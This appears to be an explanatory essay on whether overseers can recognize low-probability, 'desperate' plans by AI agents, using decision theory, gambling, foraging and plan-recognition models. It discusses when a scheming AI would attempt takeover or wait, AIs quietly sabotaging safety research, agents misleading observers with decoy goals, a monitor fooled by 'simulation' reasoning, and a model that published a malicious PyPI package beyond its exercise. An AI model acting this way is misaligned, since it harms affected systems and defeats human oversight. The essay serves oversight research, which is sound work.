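# How a plan's chance of success affects whether human overseers can recognize it

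## What makes a plan desperate, and what it means to recognize one

A woman comes home late and finds she has lost her keys. The neighbor who keeps her spare set is away, and no locksmith will come before morning. So she drags a garbage bin under the small bathroom window and tries to squeeze through, though she puts her chance of success at about one in five. A man across the street sees a figure halfway up a wall in the dark and has to decide what is going on.

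AI agents get into similar positions. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps. It runs commands, reads the results and picks the next action with little or no human help. Sometimes it can't do the task the usual way because a password does not work, a file is missing, or a rule forbids the one step that would finish the job. The agent may then stop and report the problem, or it may try something else, which could be harmful or forbidden. The people responsible for the agent need to recognize a harmful or forbidden plan in time to step in, and it is not obvious whether this is easier or harder when the plan will probably fail.

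### Plans and their chances

A plan is a sequence of actions toward a goal. An onlooker usually sees only the steps taken so far and perhaps some written reasoning. A plan's "success probability" can mean either the true chance that it reaches its goal or the agent's own estimate of that chance, which helps determine which plan the agent picks.

Writers on AI risk often assume that an AI's estimate of its plan's chance of success is close to the actual chance. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) says that an AI system would rationally try to seize power only if it prefers its favorite plan for doing so to its "best benign alternative", the best plan that involves no such attempt. That comparison uses the AI's own estimate of its chance of success, which Carlsmith assumes is at least decently accurate.

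Measurements on real agents give some reason to doubt this. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked a second copy of each model to inspect the finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the tasks and predicted 77%, GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% and predicted 73%, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and predicted 61%. The size of the gap may not carry over to current agents, because newer models have replaced all three and the copy that gave the estimate had not done the work itself. The overconfidence is less likely to be an accident, since *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that every model tested also overestimated its success on a simpler set of 1,140 short Python exercises before trying them. Most could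 still predict better than chance which exercises they would solve.

In a long run the estimate also moves. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) gives a definition that suits this case. At step *t* the agent's confidence *c* should match the chance that the whole run ends in success, given everything that has happened so far:

*c*ₜ ≈ P(*Y* = 1 | *h*ₜ)

Here *h*ₜ is the history up to that step, and *Y* is 1 if the run solves the task and 0 otherwise. The target is eventual success rather than the correctness of the next step, because many different steps can lead to a good result.

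A desperate plan is one that an agent chooses despite giving it a low chance of success, because its other options look worse. The woman at the window, for example, accepts a low chance because she would otherwise spend the night on the doorstep. An agent chooses a confident plan because it expects the plan to work. "Desperate" describes the agent's situation and implies nothing about its feelings. An AI agent's estimate of a plan's chance is the number it gives when asked, or the number its choices imply. There is no agreed cut-off for "low", and a low chance alone doesn't make a plan desperate. Someone who buys a lottery ticket accepts terrible odds for the sake of the prize, even though they still have good uses for the money.

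These definitions rest on the agent's estimate, so a plan that is unlikely to work still counts as confident if the agent overrates its chances. Nobody has shown that the overconfidence Kaddour and colleagues measured carries over to agents whose usual approach is no longer available. If it does, some plans that look desperate to an outsider are confident by the agent's estimate.

### What an overseer has to judge

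An overseer is a person or team responsible for checking what an AI agent does. Overseers cannot read everything, so they rely on monitors, which are automated systems that read an agent's actions or reasoning and flag or block some of them. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that it had searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged.

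People often call a plan "legible" when an observer can make sense of it. The word covers three judgments: whether the plan is strange, what it is for, and whether it is allowed.

A plan is strange when it is far from any plan that the observer expects. Planning researchers, who study how machines choose sequences of actions, call the opposite kind of plan "explicable". Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, define explicability as closeness to the observer's expectations when the observer already knows the goal, and the field has several ways to measure that closeness. In their example, a robot is crossing a grid, and the observer expects it to go straight to its destination. The robot takes a roundabout path because its arm sticks out and might hit the wall. An observer who does not know about the arm finds the path strange, even though nothing is wrong with it.

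Inferring the goal is a separate problem, for which the planning literature uses the word "legibility" in a narrow technical sense. A legible plan reduces the observer's uncertainty about which goal the agent is pursuing. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, express this with probabilities. The observer starts with several candidate goals and updates on each action, and the most legible plan brings the observer closest to certainty about the true one. Such plans tend to be less efficient because the agent does extra work to make its goal clear. Goal legibility matters most early on. Once a plan is complete, the result usually reveals the goal, as Chakraborti and colleagues point out, but by then it is too late for an overseer to intervene.

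Whether a plan is out of bounds depends on facts that may not show in the actions, such as who owns the system, what the instructions allowed and who would bear the damage. None of the concepts Chakraborti and colleagues define covers permission. The man across the street can see at once that climbing a wall at night is strange, and he can correctly infer that the climber wants to get into the house, but he would still be mistaken to call the police, because the house is hers.

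For oversight, recognizing a plan means correctly judging what it is for and that it is out of bounds. Noticing that a plan is strange does not count as recognizing it, though it may give the overseer a reason to look again. Some forbidden plans don't look strange. For example, a bookkeeper who pays invoices from a supplier that does not exist makes payments that look like any others. Chakraborti and colleagues also allow for this case, noting that an agent can behave as the observer expects, and even reach the goal the observer has in mind, while actually doing something else.

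An incident in Anthropic's review shows the opposite failure. During a security exercise, the model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. It published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and real systems installed the package. Few people would expect that route in an exercise about a single machine. The goal was plain throughout, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. Yet a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning missed the incident when Anthropic later ran the transcript through it. The reasoning repeatedly described the surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor accepted that description. It therefore did not count the harm as real or recognize that the plan was out of bounds,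 despite the strange route and openly stated goal.

Human reviewers had a different kind of trouble with the same material. In July, Anthropic knew that its models had entered real systems without permission and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, after a longer analysis, it attributed them to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

### The claims and their rival

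Desperate plans may be stranger than confident ones, mainly when the agent has run out of ordinary fallbacks. An agent will mostly do a task the way an observer would expect if it can. If it can't, it has to do something else, but people and agents in trouble often have fallbacks that would not surprise an observer, such as calling a locksmith when locked out.

Desperate plans may also be harder to recognize, because overseers prepare for attempts that could work. A bank's security staff think about the vault, the codes and the employees who know them, not about schemes with almost no chance of success. If someone tries such a scheme, the staff may mistake it for a malfunction, a misunderstanding or a joke. But an odd plan also attracts attention, so the claim holds only if the oddness hinders overseers' understanding more than it helps by prompting a second look.

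There are good arguments for the rival view that desperate plans are clumsier and easier to notice than confident ones. An agent with many workable options can choose the one that looks most innocent. Chakraborti and colleagues describe how an agent that can predict an observer's inferences can mislead the observer by taking steps that fit several goals equally well, or steps that make a decoy goal look likelier than the real one. An agent with a single poor option has no such freedom. Its attempts are also more likely to fail, leaving error messages, repeated tries and half-finished work for someone to find.

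A more basic reason to expect the rival view to fit the data is that, where overseers can stop a plan, being noticed makes it more likely to fail. A forbidden plan that anyone would spot therefore has a low chance of success. Low odds and high visibility would tend to go together among such plans even if desperation had no effect on how a plan looks. Anyone who finds that failed plans were more conspicuous than successful ones has to rule out this explanation before concluding that desperation made the failures conspicuous.

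A plan that an AI is confident in can also look strange. *The way AGI wins could look very stupid*, an essay on an online forum, argues that a superhuman AI's winning strategy might strike people as dumb, much as early chess computers won with moves that looked ugly. One commenter disputes the example, holding that the old programs played ugly moves because of their limitations and that stronger play tends toward elegance. Another points to speedruns, in which players finish a video game as fast as possible by methods that look insane to a casual player but work far better than normal play. A third answers that such tricks usually take a great many attempts on an exact copy of the game. This last point seems the most useful here, because an agent acting in the outside world seldom gets to rehearse. These analogies all come from games, where everyone knows the goal and the legal moves, so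 they bear on how strange a plan might look but hardly at all on whether overseers could recognize it.

### One agent in trouble, or a weaker agent

"Plans with a lower chance of success" can refer to two different comparisons. One follows a single agent as its options get worse, such as the same model on the same task with a working password and then without it. The other compares a weaker agent with a stronger one on the same task. The weaker agent has a lower true chance, but it also makes more blunders, knows less about what overseers expect and is probably worse at hiding things. If its plans look odd, lack of skill explains that just as well as desperation does. A strong agent in a hopeless position may carry out a long shot smoothly. In chess, a beginner may blunder in a winning position, while a grandmaster who is losing may set a trap with a natural-looking move.

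In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played five games against the champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, at a stage when it rated its position as winning, it played a move that commentators took for a blatant mistake, and it went on to win. In the fourth, it put its chance of winning at about 70%, but that estimate collapsed within a few moves, and it then played a series of moves that commentators considered very bad. Because AlphaGo made odd-looking moves when its estimate was high as well as when it was low, an onlooker could not have inferred the estimate from the board.

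Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates of the chance of success partway through each run, from a copy of the model that read the record so far. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. The decline was nearly the same in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so a falling estimate is weak evidence that an agent's real options have narrowed. A researcher who wants to study desperate plans would do better to close off the options deliberately.

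Both comparisons apply to systems that are almost able to cause serious harm. Such a system is less skilled than its successors and has fewer good options. The dispute over whether its failed attempts would warn people in time involves both differences.

No known study has varied a plan's chance of success and measured whether overseers recognized the plan, so the evidence is indirect. Decision theory describes when an agent would choose a plan that will probably fail, and planning theory describes which plans an observer should find strange. Psychologists have studied how people judge unusual and unlikely actions, mostly those of other people. In experiments on AI agents, researchers have blocked the usual way to reach a goal and recorded what the agents did, generally without asking whether a human observer would have understood it. The incidents of 2026 involved real systems and real harm,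 but investigators had to reconstruct the agents' expectations afterward. Replays of those incidents through monitors measure detection, but only by software and after the fact, and they include no comparison set of plans the agents expected to work.

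## When an agent will choose a plan that probably fails

Suppose the woman who has lost her keys could wait in a warm café that stays open all night. She probably wouldn't try to climb through the bathroom window, because a one-in-five chance of reaching her bed isn't worth the risk of a fall. If the café has closed and it is raining, she may take the same one-in-five chance, because waiting has become worse. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, expresses this comparison as a formula.

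### The break-even chance

Let *S* be the value of success to the agent, *F* the value of failure, and *W* the value of not trying, or waiting. Let *p* be the agent's own estimate of the plan's chance. On average, trying is worth *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F*, so an agent that goes by averages will try when

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *W*

Subtracting *F* from both sides and dividing by *S* − *F*, which is positive as long as success is better than failure, gives the break-even chance:

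*p* > (*W* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

The values can be on any scale that captures how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another.

Suppose the woman values sleeping in her bed at 100 and a night outside with a sprained wrist at 0. If she can wait in the café, which she values at 60, she should climb only if her chance of success is above 60%. If she has to wait on the doorstep in the rain, which she values at 5, she should climb if her chance is above 5%. She estimates her chance at 20%, so she should climb in the second case but not in the first.

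An enormous prize also lowers the break-even chance. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) imagines an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It could make about a dozen during training before its developers noticed and modified it, or it could behave well for now, on the faint chance of escaping later and making 10⁷⁰. The break-even chance for behaving well is around 10⁻⁶⁹, and it would still be negligible if the AI could safely make a million paperclips today. It is this low because the prize is so large, whereas in a desperate choice the break-even chance is low mainly because *W* is low.

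A penalty for failure lowers *F*, but it does little to deter an agent that expects waiting, *W*, to be almost as bad. If failure is far worse for the woman than a sprained wrist, so that *F* is −100, and *W* is 5, she needs a chance of success above 52.5% for the plan to be worth trying. If *W* is −95 instead, she needs only a chance above 2.5%.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* uses the same quantities under other names. It lists five things that affect whether an AI would try to take over: its satisfaction with the best alternative, its ambition, its inhibitions, its chance of success and its aversion to failure. In a later essay, Carlsmith applies almost the same scheme to an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false name.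 *S* is what the money would be worth to her in that life (ambition), minus her distaste for the lying and stealing needed to get it (inhibition). *F* covers everything from a hack that fails without anyone noticing to a prison sentence, and *W* is how content she is with her job. At even odds, she should steal only if her job is worth less to her than the midpoint between *S* and *F*.

Inhibitions matter more to an agent with few options. Carlsmith points out that an AI that could take over easily and in many ways could probably find a way that avoided whatever it was reluctant to do. Such an AI would also have little reason to think about failure. But if an AI has only one poor option, and that option involves something it strongly wants to avoid, such as harming people, *S* shrinks and the AI may turn the plan down even though waiting is bad.

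### Whether an AI can afford to wait

Unlike Carlsmith's employee, who still has her job if she does nothing, an AI that does nothing may not stay as it is. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on an online forum, considers an AI that hides a goal its developers would not want. The essay gives reasons why waiting until victory is almost certain, as many people expect such an AI to do, might be a poor choice for the AI.

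If the AI waits, further training could change its goal by accident, even if it performs perfectly, because training does nothing to preserve a goal that has no effect on performance. Developers might also apply new safety techniques or replace the model with a better one. Carlsmith adds that a model at a second-tier company might foresee that, by the time it could act, many other AIs with different values would be competing for power and might leave it with nothing.

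These dangers fit into the formula if waiting means holding out for a later attempt. Let *q* be the chance that the AI gets that far with its goal intact, and *p*′ the chance that the later attempt succeeds. If success is worth 100, and failure and a lost opportunity are both worth 0, then

*W* = 100 × *q* × *p*′

If an AI has a 75% chance of lasting until it can make an attempt with an 80% chance of success, its overall chance of success if it waits (*W*) is 60%. If it has a 10% chance of lasting until it can make an attempt with a 50% chance of success, *W* is 5%. Given the option to act today with a 10% chance of success, the first AI would wait and the second would act.

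*Can the AI afford to wait?* suggests that an AI would weigh the rate of "goal decay" against the rate at which its chances improve. Suppose it has a 20% chance each year of losing its goal or its opportunity. Waiting a year then helps only if its chance of success grows by more than a quarter, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. An AI that already has an 80% chance gains nothing by waiting, because even if success were certain next year, the risk of losing its goal or opportunity first would leave it with an 80% chance overall. An AI with a 4% chance gains by waiting if it expects its chance to be just over 5% next year. So a weak system whose prospects are improving quickly has a strong reason to wait. It would act early only if it were very likely to lose its opportunity soon or if its prospects had stopped improving.

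A model's opportunities may well stop improving when its training ends, since the better ones will go to its successors. Carlsmith describes three generations of models, of which only the last can escape its developers. The first model gains from that escape only if the last one shares its goal. That could happen because similar training produces similar goals, or because each model manages to influence the training of the next. If neither happens, the first model has little to gain by waiting.

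*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that these hopes are weak for AIs that secretly work against their developers but have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such an AI should expect a more capable model to replace it. It would also struggle to pass on its goal, because its developers had already failed to give it the goal they wanted, and it would have to do better than they did while hiding the work.

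Yet the AI in Redwood's example never tries to take over. It finds security holes in its data center, but none promising enough to justify the risk of getting caught, so it quietly sabotages some of the safety research its developers assign to it. *W* is the value of the best alternative, which here is a little sabotage, and this AI values that more than a takeover attempt that would almost certainly fail. An AI that is short of time and likely to lose therefore won't necessarily attempt something drastic.

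People who replied to *Can the AI afford to wait?* similarly objected that an AI no stronger than the rest of the world combined could trade with people, seek legal rights, or publish arguments for its values that might outlast it. Any of these could raise *W* well above the value of a doomed attack. Another commenter doubts that AIs will have fixed goals, in which case they would not fear losing them to retraining, but still thinks that premature attacks are very likely on the usual pessimistic assumptions, mostly because of overconfidence.

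In a third exchange, two commenters disagree about how rational such systems would be. One expects the first AIs capable of a takeover to vary, with some acting too early and others waiting too long. The other answers that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of disempowering humanity would reason quite well overall, though less capable ones may act recklessly before then. The first replies that an AI could be good at predicting the world and still be poor at reasoning about its own values and future selves. This seems fair, because the decision to wait depends on that kind of reasoning. If it is right, some weak AIs would make attempts that are unwise according to the formula, though these failures would not necessarily come before a successful attempt.

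The objection about alternatives weakens the essay's argument the most, because it disputes the claim that *W* is low. But some of those alternatives exist only if people provide them. Redwood proposes that developers offer deals in which the AI reveals its misalignment and helps with safety work, and the developers give money to a foundation that acts on the AI's behalf.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) works out what such an offer might cost. Take an AI that believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and would end up with nothing if it failed. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, only an offer of more than half the universe would make it cooperate. Forethought, a research organization, therefore suggests training AIs to be averse to risk, for example by giving them something close to the utility function

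*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*)

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility never rises above 1, however much the AI owns, so a takeover is worth at most 0.5 to it. A promise of about $394 is worth slightly more than that, even if the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep the promise. Without any offer, however, risk aversion makes no difference. If waiting and failing both leave the AI with nothing, *W* equals *F*, and the break-even chance is zero.

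Such offers may not be available when they matter. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that one company, or a group of outside researchers, may lack the authority to promise what the AI wants. If AI progress is very fast, there may also be little time between when developers can control an AI without paying it and when it is too powerful to buy off. The case for early, desperate attempts thus depends on several quantities, including what people will offer, and the values used for these quantities in the examples are assumed, not measured.

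### Bold play

The break-even formula takes a plan's chance of success as given, but an agent in trouble may be able to take its risk in several ways, some much better than others. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied an idealized case in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). A gambler needs a certain sum by morning and has only a fraction of it. Any smaller amount is useless, and the only way to get the rest is to play a casino game whose odds favor the house.

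Suppose the gambler has 20 units and needs 100. Each bet pays even money, so a win gains the amount staked, and the gambler wins 40% of the time. Under what Dubins and Savage call bold play, the gambler stakes everything, or just enough to reach 100 if that is less. Write *f*(*x*) for the chance of reaching 100 from *x* units:

*f*(20) = 0.4 *f*(40)

*f*(40) = 0.4 *f*(80)

*f*(80) = 0.4 + 0.6 *f*(60)

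*f*(60) = 0.4 + 0.6 *f*(20)

At 20 and at 40 the gambler stakes everything, so a loss ends the game. At 80 a stake of 20 is enough, and a loss leaves 60. At 60 the stake is 40, and a loss leaves 20, where the gambler started. Substituting each line into the one above it, from the bottom up, gives

*f*(80) = 0.64 + 0.36 *f*(20)

*f*(40) = 0.256 + 0.144 *f*(20)

*f*(20) = 0.1024 + 0.0576 *f*(20)

The last line has the solution *f*(20) = 0.1024 / 0.9424, or about 10.9%.

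A more cautious gambler might bet one unit at a time. The chance *g*(*x*) of reaching 100 from *x* units is then 0.4 *g*(*x* + 1) + 0.6 *g*(*x* − 1), with *g*(0) = 0 and *g*(100) = 1. It follows that each additional unit raises the chance by 1.5 times as much as the unit before it (0.6 divided by 0.4). Adding up these steps gives

*g*(20) = (1.5²⁰ − 1) / (1.5¹⁰⁰ − 1)

This is about 8 in 10¹⁵. The cautious gambler will go broke.

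Both gamblers face the same odds and lose an average of 20% of the stake on each bet, but they stake different total amounts. Bold play lasts fewer than two bets on average and stakes about 46 units in all. The one-unit gambler makes about 100 bets, enough for the house advantage to use up the original 20 units. Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are unfavorable.

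When the odds favor the gambler, small bets work better than bold play. With a 60% chance of winning each bet, one-unit bets reach 100 about 99.97% of the time, and bold play only about 32% of the time. In this game, the plan that is likely to succeed is a long series of small bets, while the best plan when the odds are poor is to bet everything. An onlooker could easily follow that second plan, so a low chance of success doesn't make a plan complicated.

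A low chance of success doesn't make a plan simple either. A plan with ten necessary steps, each with an 80% chance of working, succeeds about 11% of the time, almost exactly as often as bold play from 20 units. An overseer who knew only that an agent's plan had an 11% chance of success could not tell whether to look for one reckless act or a long chain of fairly reliable steps.

The casino comparison also leaves out oversight. Nobody is trying to stop the gambler, and a large bet is no more likely to lose than a small one. If each step an AI agent takes carries the same risk that an overseer will notice it, a short plan has the additional advantage of giving the overseer fewer chances to notice. If large steps attract more attention than small ones, a longer plan made of small steps might be better. A simple plan can also be conspicuous, just as most people in a casino would notice someone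 staking everything they had.

### Birds, thieves and leaders at war

Biologists reached a similar result by studying hunger. In 1981 David Stephens modeled a small bird in winter that must eat enough by nightfall to survive until morning. It can choose between feeding sites that provide the same amount of food on average, but some are more variable than others. According to the energy-budget rule, the bird should choose the steadier site if the average is enough to survive on and the more variable site if it isn't.

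As a made-up example, suppose the bird needs 100 units of food to survive, both sites provide 90 on average, and the amounts follow a bell curve. The bird has about a 2% chance of finding enough at a steady site with a standard deviation of 5, and about a 31% chance at a variable site with a standard deviation of 20. If both sites provided 110 on average, its chance would be about 98% at the steady site and 69% at the variable one.

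Real animals follow the energy-budget rule less reliably than this logic suggests. Thomas Caraco and colleagues reported in 1980 that yellow-eyed juncos, a small North American bird, switched toward variable rewards when their expected food fell short of their needs. But when Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson reviewed the experiments in 1996, they found that animals tended to avoid variation in the amount of food and to prefer variation in how long they had to wait for it. Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden concluded in 2013 that experiments had given the rule little support. So an agent may not gamble even when gambling gives it the best chance of success.

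In *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?*, De Courson and Nettle (2021) applied the same idea to crime. The simulated people in their model suffer a heavy extra loss whenever their resources fall below a "desperation threshold". At each step they can work alone with no change in resources, cooperate with others for a modest gain, or try to exploit a cooperating group. In the standard version, exploitation succeeds two times in three, gaining 5 units, and otherwise brings a penalty of 10, so its average gain is zero.

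Above the threshold, people in the model mostly do best by cooperating if they can trust others and by working alone if they can't. Below a critical level near the threshold, they do best by exploiting others, trustworthy or not. Doubling the penalty to 20 barely changed this, even though exploitation then lost resources on average. Raising the chance of punishment to 90% had a somewhat larger effect, making cooperation the better gamble for people very close to the threshold. People far enough below it still did best by stealing, even though the theft would almost certainly fail.

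The break-even formula explains why. Someone who will be below the threshold tomorrow whether they work, cooperate or get caught has a *W* close to *F*, so almost any chance of escape is worth taking. Better prospects without crime make that gamble less attractive. When De Courson and Nettle let low resources recover quickly by themselves, people had to be much worse off before exploitation became their best option.

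Radkani, Holton and colleagues (2023), in *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, turned the model into a game and ran four experiments with about 1,000 adults in the UK and the US. Players earned points they could exchange for money, and paid a fine for every round they spent below a threshold. In the first experiment, an attempt to steal from the other players was equally likely to gain 20 points or lose 40. The odds that a player would steal were about 2.6 times as high below the threshold as above it. Players below the threshold had also lost points since the start, which alone might have made them reckless, so later experiments added a version with no threshold. Across the four experiments, falling below the threshold increased stealing. But harsher punishment deterred players somewhat, which the model had not predicted.

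The evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2025) used monthly surveys of 472 British and French adults, who made hypothetical choices between sure sums of money and a 50% chance of €800. People took fewer risks as they felt less secure, but risk taking rose again among those who felt least secure, as the desperation threshold predicts. This pattern appeared when the researchers measured resources by people's fears of destitution or of losing their home or job, but not when they compared people's income with their unavoidable costs. The income figures may have missed something, such as savings or debts, but we would also expect this difference if people act on how desperate they believe their situation is.

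Desperate risk-taking in politics can look ordinary. In 1994 the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke described how a leader may "gamble for resurrection" by continuing a war that is going badly. The public knows less than the leader about the war's prospects and judges the leader largely by the result. If the leader expects to lose office after either a poor settlement or a defeat, then *W* and *F* are equally bad, and any chance of victory is a reason to keep fighting. But if victory is worth 100 to the country, a settlement 40 and a defeat 0, the country should fight on only if its chance of winning is above 40%.

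A leader who expects to win would also keep fighting, so citizens watching the war cannot easily tell a confident leader from a desperate one. They know what the leader is trying to achieve but not how likely the leader thinks success is, so they can't judge whether continuing the war serves them or only the leader.

### What the theory leaves out

These models predict when an agent will take a risk, but not how strange its plan will look. Staking everything on one bet, stealing and fighting on are all familiar acts, and an observer might expect any of them from someone in trouble. When *W* falls, an agent becomes willing to accept plans it would once have rejected, and some of those may be strange. But a sensible agent still picks the best plan it has, and whether that plan is strange depends on which options remain and on what the observer expects.

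The theory also assumes that the agent knows its chance of success, but the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were badly overconfident. An overconfident agent might go ahead with *W* at 60 even though its true chance was far below the break-even point. An agent that underrated its chances would give up on ordinary plans that would have worked, and perhaps turn to something riskier. The formula can describe both agents' choices only if someone knows the estimates they acted on, and an overseer who sees only their actions doesn't know those estimates.

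## How planning theory predicts which plans look strange

Planning researchers, who want people to understand the robots that work beside them, have developed formulas for how strange a plan should look to a particular observer. The formulas take into account what the observer believes about the planner's other options. For example, the woman climbing through her bathroom window at midnight surprises a stranger, but not a friend who has just heard on the phone that she lost her keys. Both see the same plan, with the same one-in-five chance of success, but they have different beliefs about what else she could do. The formulas can also be used to check whether a low chance of success makes a plan look stranger.

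### Three measures

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, start from the observer's mental model of the agent, meaning what the observer believes about the agent's goal, its starting point, the actions open to it and what each action costs. The model implies a set of plans that the observer would expect. A plan's explicability score depends on its distance from the nearest of these:

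*E*(π) ∝ −min *D*(π, π′)

Here π is the agent's plan, π′ stands for each expected plan in turn, and *D* is the distance between two plans. The book leaves the choice of distance open. It could be the extra time or other resources the agent's plan uses, such as the minutes a detour adds, or depend on which actions the two plans share.

A plan is more predictable when an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first few steps can think of fewer ways it might continue. Chakraborti and colleagues show that a plan can be explicable without being predictable. If three equally short paths lead to a door, nobody will be surprised when a robot takes one of them, but nobody can say beforehand which it will be. Conversely, a robot that sets off on a strange detour with only one way out is predictable from then on, although its path is still strange. An overseer who can't explain an agent's behavior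 may therefore still be able to predict its next steps and block them.

For goal legibility, which concerns how easily the observer can infer the goal, Persiani and Hellström use this formula:

*L*(π, *g*) = *H*(*T*, *P*(*G* | π) *P*(π))

*T* puts all the probability on the true goal *g*. *P*(*G* | π) is the observer's probability for each candidate goal after seeing the plan, *P*(π) is the prior probability of seeing that plan, and *H* measures how similar the two sides are. To score an unfinished plan, Persiani and Hellström apply the formula to its first *n* steps. They then combine the scores for all the beginnings of the plan into a weighted average:

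*w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*L*ₙ

*L*₁ is the legibility after one step, *L*₂ after two steps, and so on, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose, for simplicity, that *L* is the probability the observer gives to the true goal. With one four-step plan, this probability is 25% after the first step, then 30%, 60% and 95%. With another, it is 60%, then 70%, 80% and 95%. The plans are equally legible once finished, but with equal weights on each step, the first averages about 53% and the second about 76%. An overseer who has to step in early would put more weight on the first steps, which widens the gap.

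How much extra work a legible plan takes depends on the task. Persiani and Hellström generated up to 200 plans for each of a range of standard test problems and compared the most legible plan with the most efficient one. In package-delivery problems, the most legible plan was about three times as legible and three times as long. In block-stacking problems, it was 2.4 times as legible and six times as long. In problems modeled on computer break-ins, no plan was noticeably more legible than the most efficient one when the observer could see every action. An agent with few options can seldom choose a much longer plan for the sake of legibility.

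Each of these scores can change while a plan is under way. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that steps that look strange at first can become explicable once the observer sees what follows, and that the reverse can also happen. They also note that most people expect a moving robot to take a short path, but have very different expectations about how to carry out a complicated task. AI agents mostly do complicated tasks, so two competent overseers may disagree about whether a plan is strange.

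### Working backward from actions to goals

To use these measures, researchers need a way to calculate what an observer would infer. The usual method is to run a planning program in reverse, asking which goal would have made the observed actions sensible. In the version by Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, the program finds two plans for each candidate goal *G*: the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions *O* and the cheapest plan that does not. The difference in cost is

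Δ = cost(*G* with *O*) − cost(*G* without *O*)

The method assumes that an agent is exponentially less likely to choose a plan the more it costs, so that

*P*(*O* | *G*) / *P*(not *O* | *G*) = exp(−βΔ)

Since the two probabilities add up to 1,

*P*(*O* | *G*) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

The constant β sets how strongly the agent prefers plans with lower cost. The agent ignores cost when β is zero and almost always chooses a plan with the lowest possible cost when β is high. To get a new probability for each goal, the observer multiplies each result by the goal's prior probability, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1.

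Ramírez and Geffner illustrate this with an agent that walks across a grid toward one of six goals, A to F. Each straight step has length 1 and each diagonal step has length √2. After six steps, the shortest route to A that includes those steps has length 7 + 3√2, or about 11.2, while the shortest route that doesn't has length 1 + 5√2, or about 8.1. The difference, Δ, is about 3.2. With β = 1, an agent heading for A would take those six steps with probability 0.04. For C, Δ is about 0.8 and the probability is 0.30. If all the goals were equally likely at the start, C is now more than seven times as likely as A. The agent is actually taking a roundabout path to E, which becomes the clear favorite only at around the eleventh step.

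One of Ramírez and Geffner's tests resembles the oversight of AI agents. A simulated hacker attacks a group of servers to vandalize them, steal information or gain access, and the program must infer which attacks the hacker intends. Given roughly two actions from a plan of about 18, the program always ranked the true goal as most likely or tied for most likely, and it narrowed about 15 candidates to fewer than two on average. However, Ramírez and Geffner took the hacker's actions from the most efficient plan for each goal, and they gave the program a complete list of the possible goals and every action available to the hacker. The overseers of an agent in trouble may have no such list, and the agent may not be following a plan they would consider efficient.

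### The vent and the door

Ramírez and Geffner's model can't represent a plan that might fail, because every action in it is deterministic. One way to include the chance of success is to set a plan's cost to −ln *p*, where *p* is that chance. This works because the logarithm turns the product of the steps' chances into a sum of their costs. For example, two steps that each have a 50% chance of success have a cost of 0.69 each and 1.39 together, which is −ln 0.25.

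As an invented example, suppose a man wants to get into a storeroom and can try either the door or a ventilation shaft. Let *v* be the chance that the observer gives the vent and *d* the chance that the observer gives the door. With β = 1,

Δ = −ln *v* + ln *d* = ln(*d* / *v*)

*P*(vent) = 1 / (1 + *d* / *v*) = *v* / (*v* + *d*)

The man takes the vent, which has a 5% chance of getting him into the storeroom. One observer thinks the door would have worked 90% of the time. To this observer, the probability that someone who wanted to enter the storeroom would choose the vent is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90), or 0.053, so the choice looks strange. Another observer knows that the door has rusted shut and gives it a 1% chance of working. This raises the probability to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01), or 0.83, so this observer expects him to choose the vent.

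| Vent's chance | Door's chance | Probability of taking the vent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.83 |

How strange a plan looks depends only on the ratio between its chance of success and that of the best alternative the observer believes exists. If a vent and a door each have a 5% chance of success, choosing the vent is exactly as unsurprising as it would be if each had a 90% chance. A low chance therefore makes a plan look strange only when the observer believes another plan has a better chance.

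The size of the surprise depends on β. An agent with β = 1 is fairly careless, since it takes a vent with a 5% chance of success one time in 19 even when a door with a 90% chance is available. With β = 2, the observer who believes the door offers that 90% chance gives the agent a 0.003 probability of taking the vent, while the other observer gives it 0.96. With β = ½, these probabilities are 0.19 and 0.69. The observer who believes in the 90% chance is more surprised in every case.

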